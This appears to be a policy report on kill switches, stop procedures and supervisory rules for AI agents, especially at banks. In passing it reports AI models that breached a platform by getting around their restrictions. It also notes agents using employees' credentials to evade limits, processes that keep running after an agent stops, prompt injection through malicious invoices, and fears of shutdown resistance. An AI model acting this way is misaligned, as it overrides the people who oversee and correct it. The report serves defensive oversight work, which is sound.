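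Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems are "not yet at the point" where they take over computers and can't be shut down. This argues against one reason for a kill switch, the fear that a system will resist shutdown. Knight's router did not resist shutdown, but staff had no procedure for disconnecting it. Monitoring would alert the people in charge to a problem, but they would still need a way to stop the system.

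Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in programs that analyse prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds largely answer his concern about who must build one, but a hospital's prescription program would still stop if it ran on a covered model that DHS ordered stopped. The draft requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and an order must be proportionate. The company would have to warn users only "to the extent practicable".

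A broad stop imposed by another party has already disrupted work for Salesloft's customers. An organisation whose agents all depend on one model should therefore decide in advance which work staff will take over by hand and which can wait.

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should hold the switch when AI is embedded in business software. Both probably need one, for different faults. The customer is usually the first to notice a fault such as an invoice agent paying the wrong supplier, and can suspend that agent without affecting anyone else. If the fault is in the model itself, only its developer can stop it everywhere. A government order makes sense when the developer cannot or will not act, but the threshold should be high because so many unrelated users would lose the service.

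Neither bill requires a universal off switch for AI, since each company would be responsible only for its own systems. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security sells tools for monitoring agents, compares a universal switch to shutting down the whole internet and advises organisations to control their own agents. He is right that no single switch could reach every copy of every model.

### What voluntary frameworks ask for

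An organisation whose agents fall outside these laws can still follow official guidance. It cannot be fined merely for ignoring that guidance, but a court or regulator may consider the guidance when judging whether the organisation took reasonable care. A certifiable standard is also voluntary, but it sets requirements that an outside auditor can check, and a customer may insist on certification before signing a contract.

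The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for those mechanisms. This trigger is wider than the EU's, because it would cover an invoice agent that overpays suppliers and harms only its owner. The framework also recommends an inventory of AI systems and a safe process for retiring them. It does not specify how quickly a system should stop. NIST wrote it before agents were in common use, so it contains little guidance on identifying an individual agent or limiting what that agent passes to another.

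NIST began to fill that gap in February 2026, when it announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. That month, its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, and asked industry how existing identity standards could be applied to agents. The paper is the start of a project and contains no requirements that an organisation could claim to meet.

Giella reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would direct NIST to write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and letting people grant and revoke their access. Of the American bills described here, it is the closest to an agent-validity check, and it would matter more to an ordinary bank than a shutdown duty on a few model developers would. It would not settle whether a change to an agent's model or instructions requires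 a new approval.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is also guidance, but was written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, and to have procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline. It says each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it. It also recommends human approval at important points, particularly before actions that are hard to reverse. These recommendations are close to the design in the first section, but an organisation still has to choose the limits and test whether the shutdown procedures work.

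ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the certifiable standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its use of AI. An annex lists controls on matters such as monitoring systems in operation and dealing with suppliers, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. The certificate covers the management system, not a particular product, so an auditor may confirm that a bank has an incident procedure without testing the stop button on its credit-scoring agent. The certificate also does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under that law.

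| Instrument | Status | On stopping | On the agent's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Stop in a safe state; suspend, disable or recall | No specific rule for agents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Stop or restrict the largest commercial models | None |
| NIST framework of 2023 | Guidance | Be able to deactivate, with a named person responsible | Inventory of systems |
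| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Be able to take an agent offline | Own identity, tied to a person or department |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Manage through risk assessment and monitoring | No specific rule for agents |

None of them sets a maximum stop delay, so an organisation that adopts any of them still has to measure its own.

### Revoking authority by contract

Companies can settle some of these questions in their contracts without waiting for legislation. A contract can require a payment provider to take part in a shutdown like Zhu and Wang's, name the people who may order a stop, set a maximum delay in minutes, and specify who pays for any action accepted after that delay.

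Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that would record each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Software would check the agent's actions against contracts written partly in code, and this check could include the applicable law. Revocation, which they call a "legal kill switch", would end the agent's authority.

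A shared registry would let a supplier check whether an agent still had authority before accepting its order. At present, a company may suspend its purchasing agent at noon and find that a supplier, unaware of the suspension, accepted a contract from it at 12:05. The two companies may then argue over who should bear the loss.

It is still a proposal, however. Its limits and open questions, according to Blycha and colleagues, include empirical validation, the legislation it would need and the treatment of participants outside the system. A supplier that never consults the registry would keep accepting orders. For now, a company can get part of the benefit from an ordinary contract clause that requires the supplier to check an agent's status before each order and to bear the loss if it does not.

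## How US banks are limiting and stopping their own agents

A bank can limit the agents it runs itself without a new law or a supplier's consent. On 23 November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents in response to the OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face in July. The report, carried by the Hindustan Times, relies almost entirely on unnamed people at banks and in the industry. Reuters did not specify which banks had adopted each measure or give figures for the limits.

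According to these sources, no bank has had such an incident so far, but several have set up internal teams to study how the models got around their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses. Many banks had restricted their agents before July and have since tightened those restrictions, according to cash.ch's *Insider*, a German version of the Reuters report.

The only named person who discussed the banks' own agents was Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. He said deployed agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal. If so, banks need limits that still work when tests miss something.

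### The measures and what they limit

For each measure, the table shows how many unnamed sources supported it and which of the three checks, or which term in the first section's bound on loss, it affects.

| Reported measure | Sources | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems | 4 | Which actions are possible at all |
| Getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | 4 | Detection time and stop delay |
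| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | 1 | Total time in which it can do harm |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | 1 | Total number of actions |
| Restricting credentials and the systems an agent may use | 2 | Value per action; routes around the gate |
| Managing agents' identities and access like those of other users | 2 | Agent validity |
| Keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach | 1 | Routes around the gate; detection time |
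| Studying how to detect agents that use employees' credentials | 4 | Agent validity |
| Reviewing kill switches that also find processes an agent created | 4 | Suspension and stop delay |
| Testing backup processes | 1 | Cost of a stop |

The same people may have supported several of these claims. Three sources also said that banks had tested, reinforced or extended existing access controls since July. The number of sources is a poor guide to how far a measure has progressed. Four people described the work on kill switches but said only that banks were reviewing them, so the switches may not work yet.

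The limit on working time is probably more valuable than it sounds, because a fraud that goes unnoticed for a week could cost $16.8 million in the first section's example. If the bank ends each of that invoice agent's runs after four hours, and a clerk recognises the fraud when checking the payments before the next run, the loss is at most $400,000 even if no alarm goes off. If the software instead restarts the agent with the same instructions and memory, the limit achieves almost nothing.

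A limit on the amount of work, such as 100 payments between human reviews, would cap the loss at $250,000 no matter how fast the agent ran.

An agent that uses an employee's credentials can get around both its payment limit and a suspension. The gate applies the employee's limit, which may be $50,000, and suspending the agent does not disable the employee's login. Staff would have to block that login too, which would stop the employee from working. Keeping passwords away from agents is therefore better than detecting their misuse, but a bank needs both in case an agent finds a password in an e-mail or a file.

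The search for processes that an agent created addresses the problem in Zhu and Wang's queue example, where work continued after the agent had stopped. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that emergency controls may also need to cut the links between agents and the computers running their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. An agent can't choose its next step without its model, so cutting the links would also stop copies that staff had not found. But a program that an agent had already written and started could keep running without the model, so staff would still need to look for it.

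None of the reported measures checks whether an agent's tools have changed since approval. Separating agents from critical systems would limit the harm from a malicious update like the one to postmark-mcp, but would not detect the update.

### Keeping the bank's work going

When a bank stops an agent, the agent's work still has to be done. Banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, according to one of Reuters' sources. A loan application can usually wait a day. A fraud check has to happen before the payment leaves, so without one the bank must either hold the payment or release it unchecked. Financial-crime reviews, in which staff examine transactions that may involve money laundering, can wait longer, but banks have legal deadlines for reporting suspicious activity.

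Employees can take over the work and apply judgement to unusual cases, but a bank may not have enough employees to do so. The credit-scoring agent in the previous section handled 20 applications an hour, day and night, or 480 a day. If each application takes a loan officer half an hour, one officer can handle 16 in an eight-hour day, so replacing the agent would take 30 officers. A bank with five available would fall 400 applications further behind every day.

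The officers may also be out of practice. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a 2026 opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, distinguishes the power to override an AI system from the ability to carry on without it. If staff no longer do the task by hand, switching the system off may just remove an ability they depend on. The article recommends that control rooms occasionally work with part of their AI unavailable, to find out which decisions slow down and which operations have to stop. A bank could do the same with one loan team on an ordinary day, when a bad result would do little harm.

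A simpler automated system, such as a fixed rule that holds any payment above $1,000 to a new recipient, can handle the full volume immediately. It has no language model, so a prompt injection cannot change its behaviour. However, it will hold many legitimate payments and miss frauds that its rules do not describe. It is probably the best first backup for fraud detection, with employees reviewing the payments it holds. It would be much less useful for a financial-crime review that depends on reading letters and contracts.

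A second agent could read those documents and keep up with the work, but it might share the first agent's fault. If the tool that estimates applicants' income is wrong, any agent that calls it will produce wrong scores. A malicious document could mislead both agents, and two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes. Buying the second agent from a different vendor does not guarantee a different model. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that many vendors build their products on other companies' models, so a bank may unknowingly depend on an AI provider with which it has no contract.

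In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asked whether key financial firms should have to keep completely separate backup systems. She was discussing cyber attacks, but the idea also suits agents. A separate backup agent would need its own model, tools, credentials and memory, plus a reliable list of completed tasks so that it did not repeat them.

Even then, a bank that suspends an agent before investigating will not know in the first hour whether the second agent shares the fault. It would be safer to begin with employees and fixed rules, and bring in the second agent once staff have found the cause or tested that agent on recent cases with known answers.

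### Who may suspend an agent, and when

The quality of the backup should affect how readily a bank stops an agent. Let *C* be the cost of stopping an agent that turns out to be working properly, and *H* the harm that a faulty agent would do while staff investigated the alarm. The bank would have to stop a faulty agent anyway, so *C* matters only if the alarm is false. Suspending immediately is the better choice when the probability that the alarm is genuine exceeds:

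$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose an investigation takes 15 minutes, during which the invoice agent could make ten wrong payments totaling $25,000, while a false alarm costs $250 in staff time and late fees. All figures in this example are invented. The threshold for stopping the agent is then about a 1% chance that the alarm is real, so almost any credible alarm justifies a stop.

For a fraud-detection agent that could do the same harm, a false alarm might cost $10,000 because the bank has to hold thousands of customers' payments. The threshold for stopping the agent then rises to about 29%. If tested fixed rules serve as a backup and reduce the cost to $1,000, the threshold falls to about 4%. A bank with a good backup can therefore stop its agent on much weaker evidence.

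Anyone on duty should be able to suspend the invoice agent, and an automatic circuit breaker should be able to suspend it without human approval, because finding a senior manager could easily take longer than the investigation. For the fraud agent without a backup, the decision should go to a duty manager who understands the consequences of both suspending the agent and leaving it running, and who can be reached within minutes. Meanwhile, other staff could order a smaller measure, such as having a person review every payment the agent decides to release. If the manager has not answered after five minutes, the system could suspend the agent automatically.

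Frequent false alarms can be expensive even when each one costs little. If a bank runs 300 invoice agents and each has one false alarm a month, about ten unnecessary stops a day will cost it roughly $900,000 a year. If genuine faults are a hundred times rarer than false alarms, about 1% of alarms are genuine, and automatic suspension only just breaks even. The bank should then improve its alarm, perhaps by requiring two separate signs of trouble when the possible harm is small. Staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms are also likely to start ignoring alarms.

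Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown triggered "too aggressively or without clear standards" could itself cause economic harm. He was discussing the shutdown of a whole model that many companies use. The same formula applies there, but *C* is the combined cost to every company that loses the model.

NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for AI incidents on 16 October, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) lists among them severity scores, drills, and resuming work only when leadership is satisfied with a risk assessment. A bank could reasonably adopt all of these. But it should not use their definition of a control incident as its trigger for suspension, because the definition excludes actions caused by a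 prompt injection. An agent that pays a criminal because of a malicious invoice needs to be stopped just as quickly as one that does so on its own.

### What financial supervisors expect

Financial supervisors have published a good deal about agents, but most of it is not binding.

| Supervisor | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC (US) | Model risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable; excludes AI agents |
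| OCC (US) | Framework for examiners, November 2026 | No new requirements |
| FINRA (US brokers) | Annual oversight report, December 2025 | Suggestions; existing rules still bind |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | AI risk guidelines, November 2025 | Proposed |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry | White paper on agent safeguards, July 2026 | Industry proposal |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (UK) | Model risk principles, in force since May 2024 | Supervisory expectation |
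| Financial Conduct Authority (UK) | Existing conduct rules | Binding, but not specific to AI |

Model risk guidance covers how banks test and monitor the statistical models behind decisions such as credit scoring. The three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance in April and left out generative and agentic AI because it was "novel and rapidly evolving". According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information on its use of AI, including agents.

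The OCC (2026) partly filled that gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which uses the federal government's new term, "Super Intelligence", for what banks generally call AI. The framework points examiners to rate limits, circuit breakers, kill switches and tested fallbacks for agents, which are similar to the measures Reuters described. A large bank would be unwise to ignore it, because examiners may refer to it when they assess a bank against existing standards, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

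The OCC wants controls to depend on the possible consequences of a failure. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes several suggestions useful for an agent-validity check. A bank may record each agent's owner, provider, permissions and backup arrangements, and define in testable terms when suspension may be required. An action outside an agent's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The invoice agent in the first section, which tried to renew a software subscription, would fail for that reason. The OCC also considers whether the people overseeing an agent have the time and authority to halt it.

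Banks' binding duties come from existing law, which the OCC says AI does not change. A bank that suspends the agent checking payments against sanctions lists must still check those payments. It also remains accountable when a supplier runs the agent. These duties give a bank a strong reason to test its backups, though the framework does not require such tests.

FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers, takes a similar approach. Its suggestions include monitoring agents' access to systems, logging their actions and restricting their behaviour. A summary by Mayer Brown (2025) says firms "should" adopt controls specific to agents, but FINRA's own wording, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), is that firms "may want to consider" them. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says that its observations on agents create no new requirements and that existing rules and securities laws still apply. For example,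 a broker's agent that sends orders to an exchange remains subject to the Market Access Rule.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on managing AI risk in November 2025. They will cover agents, and MAS has said it will finalise them soon, according to Fintech News Singapore. In *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), Simmons & Simmons expects that financial institutions will have to act on the guidelines once they are in force.

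MAS and a group of financial and technology companies also published a white paper on agent safeguards in July 2026. Its central idea is a checkpoint that validates an agent's action before it takes effect, much like the gate in the first section. MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026) reports that industry pilots and sandbox tests will follow. The framework is an industry proposal, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) explains, although the MLex headline says Singapore "sets" the safeguards.

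British supervisors have not written separate rules for agents. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles as an expectation with "enforcement bite", which makes them stronger than the US guidance. The authority has discussed with banks' chief risk officers how to apply the principles to AI. Breeden and Woods told the Chancellor that most participants in a separate series of discussions did not yet see a need for detailed AI rules. The Financial Conduct Authority applies its existing rules on treating customers well and on senior managers' personal responsibility, and has indicated that it will publish examples of good and bad practice at the end of 2026.

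Breeden is less confident that existing rules are enough. In her June speech she said that British frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. She also raised the possibility of kill switches that would stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to simulate how agents might copy one another's trades. If many banks' agents reacted alike to the same event, the market could fall sharply even if each bank stayed within its own limits.
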